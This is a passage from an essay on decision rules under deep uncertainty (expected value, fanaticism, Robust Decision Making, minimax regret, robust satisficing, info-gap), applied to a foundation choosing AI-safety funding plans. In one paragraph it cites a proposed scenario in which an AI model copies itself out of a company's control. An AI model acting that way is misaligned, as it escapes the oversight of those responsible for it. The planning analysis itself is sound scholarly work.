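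Wilkinson gives a version about charity in *In defence of fanaticism*. A donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria with certainty, or fund research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain benefit. He finds this counterintuitive, but defends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

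Beckstead and Thomas show why it is hard to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable must either refuse one of the exchanges, despite the enormous gain, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

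One reply is to put an upper limit on value, so that at some point ten times as many years is hardly any better. Beckstead and Thomas argue that events in distant places and times that nobody can affect may then decide which action is best, because they determine how close the world already is to the limit. Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that neither reply does what most people want from it, because most people also dislike giving up a sure benefit for a tiny change in a middling probability, such as lowering the risk of extinction from 50% to just below 50%. Ignoring small probabilities doesn't help there, because none of the outcomes is improbable.

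Tarsney also shows that a rule against every such trade leads to circular preferences. Imagine 1,000 equally likely states of the world, each containing 1,001 units of some good. Someone who will always accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss of any size in return for a certain gain of one unit will agree to add one unit to every state and take 1,001 units from the first. She will then agree to the same exchange for the second state, and so on. After 1,000 exchanges, each of which she preferred to make, every state contains 1,000 units, one fewer than at the start, so the result is certain to be worse.

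He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that reason requires neither accepting nor refusing these wagers. His earlier work supports a similar position. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) shows that when people are uncertain enough about how much value the world contains whatever they choose, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value also dominate their alternatives, but gambles that depend on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme results do not. A planner could therefore keep using expected value for most choices without paying the mugger.

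The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a simpler position in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He thinks that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. His position doesn't specify how large a value has to be. But payoffs of 9, 5 and 8 percentage points are far too small to qualify, so the foundation can't use his argument to dismiss an ordinary calculation it dislikes.

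Tarsney's distinction also shows which AI planners face a wager of this kind. Most people who work on AI risk think both catastrophe and survival have a substantial chance, so they are trying to make a small change to a middling probability. Pessimists who put the chance of survival near zero in every world are choosing between almost certain failure and a very small chance of success. They have the strongest reason to plan for the worlds where success is possible, but their choices also depend most on numbers that nobody can estimate well. Someone who gives a world one chance in a billion could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and there may be equally unlikely worlds in which the same plan does enormous harm. Unless she has reason to think the good worlds outweigh the bad ones, the size of the possible benefit gives her no reason to choose that plan.

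## Deep uncertainty and the meaning of a robust plan

The calculations so far all need a probability for each world, and much of the disagreement has been about those probabilities. People who plan flood defences and water supplies often have the same problem, and some of them no longer try to settle on one forecast. Instead, they look for a *robust* plan, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. The foundation could do the same, but it would first have to decide how much it knows about AI's arrival and what results it would accept.

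### Between known odds and ignorance

London needs a higher wall along the Thames because climate change is making the water higher and harder to predict. Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* uses the choice of height as an example of *deep uncertainty*. If the wall is too low, London may flood, and if it is too high, taxpayers pay for protection they don't need. The wall has to last until 2100, but climate models predict poorly that far ahead, especially for one locality. Engineers can list the water levels that might occur, but they can't say with any confidence how likely each one is.

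In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a scale of uncertainty that W. E. Walker and colleagues proposed in 2003. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level for imprecise probabilities, where the evidence supports a range but no single figure. The table gives an example of each level below certainty.

| Level | What the planner can say | Example |
|---|---|---|
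| Statistical uncertainty | Each outcome has a known probability | A poker player has a 19% chance of completing her flush |
| Imprecise probabilities | Each probability lies within a range | The early world is between 10% and 50% likely |
| Scenario uncertainty | These outcomes are possible, but nobody can say how likely they are | The leading AI of 2045 may belong to a company, a government or an international body |
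| Recognised ignorance | There is little basis even for a list of outcomes | Nobody knows what kind of AI might replace today's |
| Total uncertainty | Nothing, since the planner is unaware of what she doesn't know | None, because an example would be something people had thought of |

Definitions of deep uncertainty start at different points on this scale. An encyclopaedia of operations research, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, uses the term when people can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, or when they know only that they don't know. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) also covers cases where the people involved disagree about how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. By that definition, the foundation faces deep uncertainty as soon as its trustees disagree about these relationships,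 even if each has a firm forecast.

A planner can also know much more about one part of a problem than another. The foundation might have decent evidence about when AI R&D will be fully automated, but almost none about whether its early-focused plan would remove 9 points of risk.

### What "robust" can mean

People call a plan robust for at least three reasons. It may be *acceptable everywhere*, reaching some minimum in every scenario. It may be *beneficial everywhere*, which only requires it to be better than doing nothing in every scenario. Or it may have a *stable ranking*, staying ahead of the alternatives when the probabilities change. With the minimum set at 4 points of risk reduction, the foundation's plans show how different these are.

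| Plan | Acceptable everywhere | Beneficial everywhere | Share of possible forecasts that rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-focused | No | Yes | 40% |
| Late-focused | No | No | 48% |
| All-round | Yes | Yes | 12% |

The last column gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities for the three worlds. If l is the probability of the late world, the all-round plan ranks first only when the probability of the early world is between (1 + 2l)/6 and (1 + 3l)/5. When l is 20%, for example, that range is 23% to 32%. So the all-round plan, the only one that is acceptable in all three worlds, is the best plan for the smallest share of forecasts.

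Doing some good in every future is a weak reason to choose a plan. The early-focused plan meets this standard because it lowers risk by 1 point in the late world, but the same money could have lowered it by 8 points.

Whether a plan is acceptable in every world depends on the minimum the foundation sets. If it raised the minimum to 5 points, none of its plans would qualify. An acceptable plan can also leave a large risk of catastrophe. If the risk without any plan is 30%, 25% and 20% in the three worlds, the all-round plan lowers it to 25%, 21% and 15%. Those results are acceptable only in comparison with what else the foundation could fund.

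Each plan ranks first under at least one of the forecasts considered so far, but some comparisons between two plans hold across a range of forecasts. The sprint, which scores 10, 1 and −4 points in the three worlds, can beat the early-focused plan only if the early world is more than two-thirds likely. Trustees whose estimates of that probability range from 10% to 60% can therefore agree to reject the sprint, even if they agree on nothing else.

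### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method for finding such plans, Robust Decision Making, came out of work at the research organisation RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper were separately studying problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. Their colleague Steve Bankes wanted to know how planners could use imperfect computer models to prepare for future wars rather than past ones.

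*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that runs a model many times under different assumptions to learn where each plan works and where it fails. The paper contrasts this with using models to describe a best-estimate future. Planners often take that second approach, choosing the future they consider most likely and then looking for the best plan for it.

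Robalino and Lempert (2000) used the method in *Carrots and sticks for new technology* to ask whether governments should add subsidies for low-emission energy to a carbon tax. In standard economic theory, the tax alone is better unless early buyers of a new technology also benefit other people, for instance by lowering its price or showing that it works.

They first built a model in which businesses choose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The businesses have different preferences and learn from one another's experience, and a technology can become cheaper as more businesses use it.

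The candidate plans were a tax, a subsidy, and both together. Each plan adjusted to events. The subsidy, for example, ended once low-emission technology had more than half the market, or if the technology's share was still below a fifth after 15 years.

Robalino and Lempert then generated plausible futures. Their model had more than 40 parameters, and nobody knew the right values for many of them. They kept only combinations of values that were consistent with the energy market and emissions of the mid-1990s. They also required a new technology to take at least 20 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market. Even 20 years would be faster than energy technologies had historically spread. A computer search found 1,611 combinations that met these criteria. Annual carbon emissions in these futures ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

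To compare the plans, they varied five parameters and held the rest at their average values. Four were the parameters that most affected how far low-emission technology spread, and the fifth was for the damage from climate change. In each case they calculated every plan's *regret*, the amount by which its economic output up to 2045 fell short of that of the best of the three plans. In the foundation's example, the late-focused plan has a regret of 9 points in the early world, because it removes no risk there and the early-focused plan would have removed 9 points.

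They then looked for the conditions in which each plan failed. The tax alone was best when businesses had similar preferences and learned little from one another, and when a technology's price fell little as it spread. When these effects were larger, combining the tax with subsidies generally did better. Subsidies alone were never viable.

Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only at this stage. They calculated that policymakers should prefer the combination if they thought there was at least a roughly one-in-three chance that early buyers substantially benefit others. People who put that chance at 40% and at 80% could therefore support the same policy. The foundation's thresholds of 27.5% and 35% for the early world work in the same way, because its trustees need to agree only on which side of a threshold the probability falls.

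Finally, they searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for exceptions missing from the five-parameter comparison. The tax alone also performed best in some other cases, such as when businesses didn't learn from one another or when energy prices had no effect on economic growth. Analysts can use such exceptions to redesign their plans, then repeat the process.

The model itself could still be wrong. In the simulation, businesses learn by questioning others at random, and Robalino and Lempert admitted that real businesses almost certainly don't learn that way. All 1,611 combinations shared that assumption, so they tested the plans against errors in the model's numbers but not against errors in how it represents learning.

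There is also little evidence that plans chosen this way turn out better over the long term. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new for anyone to have observed its long-run results. In his own article, Thorstad defends it as a heuristic, a practical procedure for institutions, rather than a new account of what makes a decision right. On that view, the foundation could use the method and still believe the best plan is the one with the highest expected value. The method would probably be too much work for a researcher choosing between a doctorate and a job.

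### Are AI timelines deeply uncertain?

One reason to treat AI timelines as deeply uncertain is the gap between expert forecasts of 2027 and 2050, which different definitions explain only in part. Forecasters also have no well-tested model of how research speeds up when AI does more of it, and no earlier case to check one against. Even within the AI Futures Project's simple model, one uncertain input can move the date by more than two years, and other forecasters might reject the model. Averaging such forecasts may produce a date that looks much more precise than the evidence justifies.

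Mogensen and Thorstad explain that relying on a single best guess can be dangerous, because the plan that is best on that guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose a planner gives the early world a 90% probability, the middle world 10% and the late world 0%. The sprint then removes 9.1 points of risk, and the early-focused plan removes 8.4. But under the rough version of Ord's forecast (10%, 35% and 55%), the sprint raises the risk by 0.85 points.

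The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, takes the opposite view in his work on climate change, advising people to make the best estimates they can and keep maximising expected value. The foundation has to spend its money on something, and its choice makes sense only for some probabilities. If it thinks the middle world is 40% likely and pays for the late-focused plan, it is acting as though the early world's probability is below 27.5%. If it states that figure, other people can challenge it.

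The sprint example also fits Broome's advice, because the planner's mistake was to be too confident. If she gave her own forecast and Ord's equal weight, her probabilities would be 0.50, 0.225 and 0.275. The early-focused plan would then score about 5.5 points and the sprint about 4.1.

The statistician Leonard Savage objected more generally that anyone who can say how much weight each forecast deserves can combine them into a single forecast. Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply from philosophers who think that incomplete evidence calls for imprecise opinions. On this view, none of the forecasts in a set has to be the correct one, so the weights on them aren't probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive people will find this. They think the objection is even harder to answer when analysts count futures instead of forecasts, because exactly one of those futures will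 happen. An analyst who prefers a plan because it succeeds in most of them treats them as roughly equally likely.

The way a computer picks its futures can therefore determine the result. Suppose it generates dates for full automation between 1 and 34 years after the end of 2026. The early world contains 3% of the dates if they are spaced evenly, and 20% if they are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts more of them close to the present. The late-focused plan is the best of the three in both the middle and late worlds, so it wins in 97% of the futures with the first spacing and 80% with the second. These percentages depend on how the dates were chosen, so they give the foundation no evidence about AI.

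In *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes deep uncertainty about timelines but gives a median and an 80% interval. This is inconsistent under the stricter definition, because someone who can give an interval can also rank some futures by likelihood. Ord seems to mean that an honest distribution has to be very broad.

His practice seems right for dates. The evidence is probably good enough to reject both 1% and 95% as the probability of the early world, but too weak to choose between 10% and 50%, so timelines belong in the row for imprecise probabilities. The UN's climate panel handles similar cases by stating likelihoods as ranges, along with its level of confidence. If the foundation did this, the late-focused plan would be clearly better at the lower end of its range and the early-focused plan at the upper end. The foundation couldn't decide which plan to fund from the range alone, but it would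 learn that a better forecast is worth paying for.

The payoffs are a better candidate for deep uncertainty than the dates. Forecasters get some feedback on dates each time a company releases a new model, but nobody has observed how far a safety programme lowers the risk of AI takeover. The foundation can still write down 9 points as its best guess, but it has much less evidence to check that guess against.

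### Applying the method to AI

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed Robust Decision Making study of AI safety or governance. The existing work consists of a handful of arguments and proposals.

An early proposal was to simulate governments, companies, civil society groups and users, and have a computer search for sets of policies that no alternative beats on every goal. Analysts would then test those policies in tens of thousands of futures. The proposal included two examples, one on fairness and one on existential risk, which its author described as very rough.

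A 2026 proposal suggests that someone build a shared model for think tanks, or start a consultancy to adapt one for each of them. The model would cover whether China blocks Taiwan's chip exports, blocks its imports of materials or invades; which of four things happens to the chip factories; whether the United States has stockpiled chips; and whether the Dutch government agrees to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. These four questions alone produce 48 combinations. The proposal reports no known examples of such work in AI governance, and raises the concern that think tanks wouldn't have time for it.

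Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) borrows the reasoning behind the method but runs no simulations. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, and Mengesha argues that they neglect how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry where each of these parties would file in advance its planned response to a set of scenarios. One possible scenario is that a model copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself.

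The participants wouldn't have to agree on how likely any scenario is, which is an advantage because people are unlikely to agree about timelines soon. However, Mengesha warns that organisations might file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out.

The lack of finished studies may reflect the difficulty of the problem as well as a lack of interest. Thorstad says the method suits problems people understand well enough to model. Robalino and Lempert could throw out futures that contradicted data on energy markets, but there is no comparable record of AI takeovers or narrow escapes, so simulated AI futures would largely reflect what the modellers already believed.

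A narrower study looks more feasible. The foundation could simulate how many trained safety researchers there would be at each possible date of full automation, given different training lengths and growth rates. Universities and existing training programmes have data on both. The results would show when the foundation's recruitment would start to increase the number of trained researchers, but not how much those recruits would reduce risk.

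### Scenarios the planner leaves out

Suppose the foundation's analysts rely on the Metaculus date of October 2032 and the expert panel's 2050, and therefore include only the middle and late worlds. The late-focused plan removes 5 points of risk in one and 8 in the other. It is acceptable and beneficial in both worlds. It is also the best plan in both, so it ranks first whatever their probabilities and has no regret in either. If the analysts add the early world, the plan removes no risk there and has a regret of 9.

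A larger simulation wouldn't have fixed the mistake. If the analysts had run 10,000 futures, all with full automation after 2028, the late-focused plan would have won in every one, and the result would have looked more authoritative. The number of scenarios matters less than whether they include the ones where the plans' results differ most. Leaving out a future where all three plans did equally well would not have changed the choice.

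Robalino and Lempert's search for exceptions can't solve this problem, because it finds only failures that the model's equations and ranges allow. Mengesha similarly worries that the registry's list of scenarios might be too narrow and that its filed plans might create false confidence. A shared model could make this worse. Think tanks that plan separately will probably overlook different things, but if they all use the same model, they may all be unprepared for the same event.

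Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that a plan which copes with every known scenario is more likely to cope with unknown ones, but they aren't sure they would endorse it. The argument has some force for flexible resources such as money, which a planner can use in a crisis that nobody foresaw. But the late-focused plan coped with both scenarios on the analysts' list and failed in the first one they had left out.

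A better safeguard is to start from the plan and ask what would make it fail. RAND's analysts used this approach, called *assumption-based planning*, before they developed Robust Decision Making. The late-focused plan depends on recruits finishing their training before AI R&D is fully automated. The early-focused plan depends on the foundation hiring enough people by 2028 and on the leading companies adopting the new hires' procedures. Planners easily overlook assumptions they share with their colleagues, so the foundation should show its late-focused plan to someone who expects full automation in 2027.

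## Minimax regret, robust satisficing and info-gap against expected value

Once the foundation has checked what would make each plan fail, it still has to pick one. The plan with the highest expected value is different under each of the foundation's three forecasts. Minimax regret, robust satisficing and info-gap don't require it to settle on one forecast, and on its table they mostly favour the all-round plan, but each can also lead to choices that are hard to defend.

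### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage set out minimax regret in 1951. In symbols, the regret of plan A in scenario s is

R(A, s) = max L(B, s) − L(A, s),

where L is leverage and the maximum is over every available plan B. The planner notes each plan's largest regret and chooses the plan for which this figure is smallest. The early-focused plan can fall 7 points short of the best plan, in the late world. The late-focused plan can fall 9 points short, in the early world. The all-round plan never falls more than 4 points short, so it wins.

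An older rule, the statistician Abraham Wald's *maximin*, ranks plans only by their worst result. It also favours the all-round plan, which removes at least 4 points of risk in every world. To show how cautious maximin can be, Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, imagines choosing one of four sealed envelopes. One holds either $201 or $202, and another holds one of six sums, the smallest $2 and the largest $500 million. Maximin favours the envelope with at least $201, which guarantees $199 more than the other but gives up the chance of $500 million.

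Minimax regret gives the more natural answer here. No other envelope can hold more than $786, so someone who opens the envelope with the possible fortune and finds $2 misses out on at most $784. Someone who leaves it closed could miss out on nearly $500 million. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) likewise considers maximin often too conservative for climate policy and minimax regret less conservative.

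Maximin also depends on whether planners measure the risk that remains or the points removed. If the risk without any plan is 30%, 25% and 20% in the three worlds, the early-focused plan leaves risks of 21%, 22% and 19%. Its highest remaining risk is 22%, compared with 25% for the all-round plan and 30% for the late-focused plan, so a planner applying maximin to remaining risk chooses the early-focused plan. A planner applying it to the points removed chooses the all-round plan. Regret is the same under both measures because the starting risk cancels out when one plan is subtracted from another. This is an advantage when trustees disagree about how dangerous each world is but agree on how much their plans would help.

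### How an unchosen plan changes the answer

Suppose a fourth applicant proposes a training institute, which would take experienced researchers away from current safety work to teach. It would raise risk by 1 point in the early world, make no difference in the middle world and lower risk by 15 points in the late world. The table shows the regrets before and after the foundation adds the institute to the list.

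| Plan | Early world | Middle world | Late world | Largest regret | Late world, with institute | Largest regret, with institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-focused | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Late-focused | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| All-round | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Institute | 10 | 5 | – | – | 0 | 10 |

The late-focused plan now has the smallest maximum regret, so it moves from last place to first. The foundation doesn't fund the institute and has learned nothing new about the other three plans, but the institute's proposal has changed which of those three the foundation funds.

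The result looks even stranger when the foundation compares the plans in pairs. Under minimax regret, it would choose the late-focused plan from all four, but would reject that plan if any one of the others were the only alternative. If only the late-focused and all-round plans are available, their largest regrets are 5 and 3, so the foundation would choose the all-round plan. The late-focused plan also has the higher largest regret when paired with the early-focused plan (9 against 7) or the institute (7 against 5).

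This problem is practical as well as logical, since an applicant can influence the result by submitting a proposal that nobody intends to fund. Expected value doesn't have this weakness. With probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, the institute scores 5.0 and becomes the best plan, but the other three keep their scores and order.

Minimax regret also ignores how likely the scenarios are. If the early world were 98% likely and the others 1% each, the early-focused plan would remove about 8.9 points of risk on average and the all-round plan 5.0, but minimax regret would still favour the all-round plan. If a fourth world were added in which the early-focused plan removed 10 points and the other two plans removed none, the early-focused plan would win, however unlikely that world was. Planners avoid this by leaving out scenarios they consider too improbable, but that requires at least a rough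 idea of the probabilities.

### Robust satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for searching until you find an option that is good enough, as when someone selling a house decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Lempert and his colleagues compare Robust Decision Making to Simon's approach. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) proposed robust satisficing as a general standard of rational choice when people can't meaningfully specify probabilities. The planner decides what result would be good enough, then looks for the plan that would achieve it in the widest set of circumstances.

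If r is the required result, the planner chooses the plan A for which L(A, s) ≥ r in the largest set of scenarios. The simplest way to measure that set is to count its scenarios. The plan the foundation chooses depends on r.

| Required reduction in risk | Worlds where early-focused succeeds | Worlds where late-focused succeeds | Worlds where all-round succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 2 | 3 |
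| 4 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 points | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The all-round plan is clearly best if 4 points is enough. If the foundation needs 8 points, the all-round plan fails in every world, while each specialised plan succeeds in one. A trustee who wants a particular plan can therefore argue for a requirement that favours it, just as he could argue for a forecast that does.

It also matters whether the requirement applies to the risk removed or the risk that remains. If the foundation required the remaining risk of catastrophe to be at most 22%, the early-focused plan would succeed in all three worlds, while the other two plans would succeed only in the middle and late worlds.

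Two plans can both meet a requirement in every world even if one is worse. A plan that removed 4 points in each world would always meet a requirement of 4, as would the all-round plan, which removes 5, 4 and 5. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for a good choice, so that planners can still use other reasons to choose among the plans that meet it. The foundation could then reject the first plan because it removes fewer points than the all-round plan in two worlds and the same number in the third.

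### Do probabilities come back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust satisficing. One is that measuring robustness may require the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid. The foundation's count of the worlds in which a plan succeeds depends on how it divides up the future. With a requirement of 5 points, the late-focused and all-round plans each succeed in two of the three worlds. If the foundation splits the middle world into 2029–2032 and 2033–2036, with the same payoffs in both halves, the late-focused plan succeeds in three of the four worlds and the all-round plan still succeeds in two. The split doubles the middle world's weight in the count, which has the same effect as raising its probability.

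The connection is old. In a 1972 paper, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta defined the robustness of a first step as the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it keeps possible. They noted that using this measure amounts to treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing each at 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer, using imprecise probability, that no forecast in a set has to be the correct one. This helps only planners who measure robustness over forecasts instead of worlds. Even some of those planners can't use it, because much of the literature on deep uncertainty describes probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that a correct one exists.

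Mogensen and Thorstad explain why someone might want robustness by borrowing the image of a committee inside one person's head, in which each member holds one of the forecasts that the evidence allows. Other rules for imprecise probabilities let one or two members decide. One rule permits any plan that at least one member ranks first, which could be all three plans in the foundation's case. Another ranks plans by their worst expected value, so the most pessimistic member decides. Mogensen and Thorstad think that members with more moderate forecasts should count too.

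### Why settle for good enough?

They also have to explain why planners should look for a plan that is satisfactory on many forecasts rather than one that is best on many. Simon's reason was that searching takes effort, so it can be sensible to stop early. But the foundation already has all its plans and loses nothing by comparing them.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a possible reason in the theory of elections. Under *plurality voting*, each committee member votes only for their favourite plan. The management theorist Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind in 1966, the *domain criterion*, which gives equal weight to all possible forecasts and chooses the plan that is best on the largest share of them. Under *approval voting*, which corresponds to robust satisficing, members vote for every plan they find acceptable, and the foundation gets the opposite result from the one it gets under plurality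 voting.

| Plan | Share of forecasts that rank it first | Share of forecasts on which it removes at least 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Early-focused | 40% | 52% |
| Late-focused | 48% | 60% |
| All-round | 12% | 100% |

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer approval voting because plurality voting can split the support for similar plans. In their example, 60% of voters prefer to combine a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions, its supporters may split equally between them, and the tax alone then wins with 40% against 30% for each version. If the foundation received two slightly different late-focused proposals, each might be the favourite on 24% of forecasts, and the early-focused plan would win. Anyone can divide a plan into many versions, so a rule whose result depends on such divisions is unreliable.

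Approval voting avoids this only if "acceptable" doesn't depend on what else is available. Lempert and his colleagues usually call a plan acceptable if its regret is small, partly because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed requirement instead, which would stop the institute's proposal from changing the order of the other plans. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were already unavoidable, every climate policy would have zero regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe. The same is true of an AI future where no plan can help.

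Approval voting may not be the best alternative, as Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge, because other voting methods need no threshold. Suppose the committee votes on the foundation's plans in pairs, with every forecast again weighted equally. The all-round plan beats the early-focused one on 60% of forecasts and the late-focused one on 52%, even though it is the favourite on only 12%. This is a good argument for the all-round plan that doesn't depend on the idea of "good enough".

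### Info-gap

Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap* decision theory for cases where people have a best estimate but don't know how wrong it may be. The planner chooses a required result and works out how large an error in the estimate each plan can tolerate before it might miss that result. *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim 2020) contrasts this with optimising, in which the planner treats the best estimate as correct and picks the plan with the highest payoff.

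The foundation can start from a best estimate of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To represent error, it takes a share h of the total probability away from that forecast and gives it to whichever world is worst for the plan. If E(A) is the plan's expected value on the best estimate and m(A) its payoff in its worst world, then the plan guarantees

(1 − h) × E(A) + h × m(A).

A plan's robustness for a requirement r is the largest h at which it still guarantees at least r. The early-focused plan guarantees 5.6 − 4.6h, and the all-round plan guarantees 4.7 − 0.7h. The late-focused plan guarantees 3.1 − 3.1h, which is less than either of the others at every h.

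| Required points | Error that early-focused tolerates | Error that all-round tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 13% | None, since it falls short even on the best estimate |
| 4.6 | 22% | 14% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 29% |
| 4.0 | 35% | 100% |

The two plans tolerate equal error when the requirement is about 4.54 points. The early-focused plan is more robust when the requirement is higher, and the all-round plan is more robust when it is lower. Info-gap therefore favours the early-focused plan when the foundation sets a high target, because the all-round plan cannot reach such a target even if the estimate is right.

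Ben-Haim also defines a measure of *opportuneness*, the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. If the foundation hoped for 6 points, the early-focused plan would need 12% of the probability to move to the early world. The late-focused plan would need 59% to move to the late world, and the all-round plan could never score more than 5.

### The dispute over info-gap

Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects that info-gap is maximin under another name and unsuitable for severe uncertainty. His proof of the first claim treats the tolerated error, h, as something the planner chooses along with the plan. The planner scores h if the plan meets the requirement for every forecast within that error, and 0 if it fails for any of them. Choosing the plan and h with the best worst-case score gives the same answer as info-gap.

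Ben-Haim (2010) agrees that a modeller can always describe info-gap choices in this way, but he argues that the two methods can still lead to different plans. Both men are right about the mathematics. In practice, users of ordinary maximin have to state a maximum error, while info-gap users have to state a requirement. Suppose the foundation thinks the error could be as large as 40%. The all-round plan then guarantees 4.42 points and the early-focused plan 3.76, so maximin favours the all-round plan. But if the foundation needs 4.6 points, neither plan guarantees enough, and info-gap favours the early-focused plan because it reaches 4.6 over a wider range of errors.

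Sniedovich's more damaging criticism is that info-gap is a local analysis. It starts from one estimate, works outwards, and stops examining a plan at the first failure. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), he equates its measure of robustness with the radius of stability, an established measure. He explains on his website, *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, that this measure suits small disturbances around a known value. But under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be little better than a guess.

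The foundation's late-focused plan illustrates the problem. With a requirement of 4 points, it has zero robustness under info-gap because it scores only 3.1 on the best estimate. Yet it reaches 4 points on 60% of all possible forecasts, compared with 52% for the early-focused plan. Changing the best estimate can also change the choice. With a requirement of 4.6 points and best-estimate probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, the late-focused plan becomes the most robust, though it tolerates an error of only 4%.

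Ben-Haim replies that info-gap considers a series of widening ranges, which usually expand without limit and so eventually include any forecast. He accepts that a different estimate usually leads to a different decision, but says the method measures how wrong the estimate can be before a plan fails, without assuming the estimate is right. This answers the charge that info-gap considers only small errors. But the method still rates a plan poorly if it fails close to the estimate and succeeds almost everywhere else, so planners need some reason to think the truth is more likely to be near their estimate than far from it.

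Ben-Haim has also published theorems showing that, under particular conditions, any change to a plan that increases its robustness also increases its probability of success. The planner can then maximise that probability without knowing what it is. The foundation would have to show that those conditions hold for AI timelines before relying on these theorems.

### The case for and against expected value

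Savage himself later supplied one of the main arguments for expected value. He proved that someone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as though they had assigned a probability to every scenario and were maximising an expected value. His conditions rule out the effect that the institute had on the other plans.

Minimax regret can also select a plan that no set of probabilities would justify. Suppose the all-round plan removes only 3, 2 and 3 points in the three worlds. Its largest regret is then 6, compared with 7 and 9 for the other plans, so minimax regret still favours it. But whatever probabilities the foundation assigns to the worlds, either the early-focused or the late-focused plan has a higher expected value. If the foundation could split its money equally between those two, it would remove 4.5, 4 and 4.5 points, which is better than the all-round plan in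 every world.

One familiar argument for expected value, that good and bad luck average out over many decisions, is weaker for AI planning than for insurance or poker. A foundation may make hundreds of grants, but if they all depend on when AI R&D is fully automated, one piece of bad luck affects all of them. The argument from consistency doesn't depend on repetition, so it is the better one for AI planners.

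The main objection to expected value is that it requires more precision than the evidence supports. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that trying to maximise it may be self-deceptive when nobody can specify the probabilities. Small changes in probability can also change which plan is best. With the middle world at 40%, the foundation's best plan changes twice as the early world's probability rises from 27% to 36%, and few forecasters would claim to be able to distinguish between those two probabilities.

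Although the ranking changes abruptly at each threshold, the two best plans have nearly the same expected value close to it, so choosing the wrong one loses little. The foundation loses a lot only if its forecast is badly wrong. The next table compares the plans for early-world probabilities from 10% to 50%, the range the evidence seemed to allow, with the middle world again at 40%.

| Plan | Value if early world is 10% likely | Value at 30% | Value at 50% | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
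|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-focused | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Late-focused | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| All-round | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The all-round plan has the highest expected value at the middle of the range. Its lowest expected value is higher than any other plan's, and its largest shortfall is smaller. It is also the only plan that reaches 4 points across the whole range. The foundation can therefore fund it without first deciding which rule is correct.

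The agreement depends on the range. If better evidence narrowed it to between 10% and 30%, the late-focused plan would have the highest expected value at the midpoint (5.2 points, against 4.6 for the all-round plan). Its largest shortfall would be only 0.2 points, against 1.4 for the all-round plan. Maximin would still favour the all-round plan, but only because it does 0.2 points better at the 30% end.

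Calculating regret across forecasts instead of worlds keeps much of regret's appeal without ignoring likelihood altogether. A world to which every reasonable forecast gives a very low probability has little influence unless its payoffs are enormous. The problem with the institute remains, because adding a plan can still change the shortfalls of the others.

### When the robust choice is the vigorous one

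Robustness usually favours the moderate plan in the foundation's table, but a study of climate policy gives a different result. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) looked for a path of emission cuts that would do well whichever model of the climate and the economy was correct. It combined five scenarios for population and growth, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming into 100 models.

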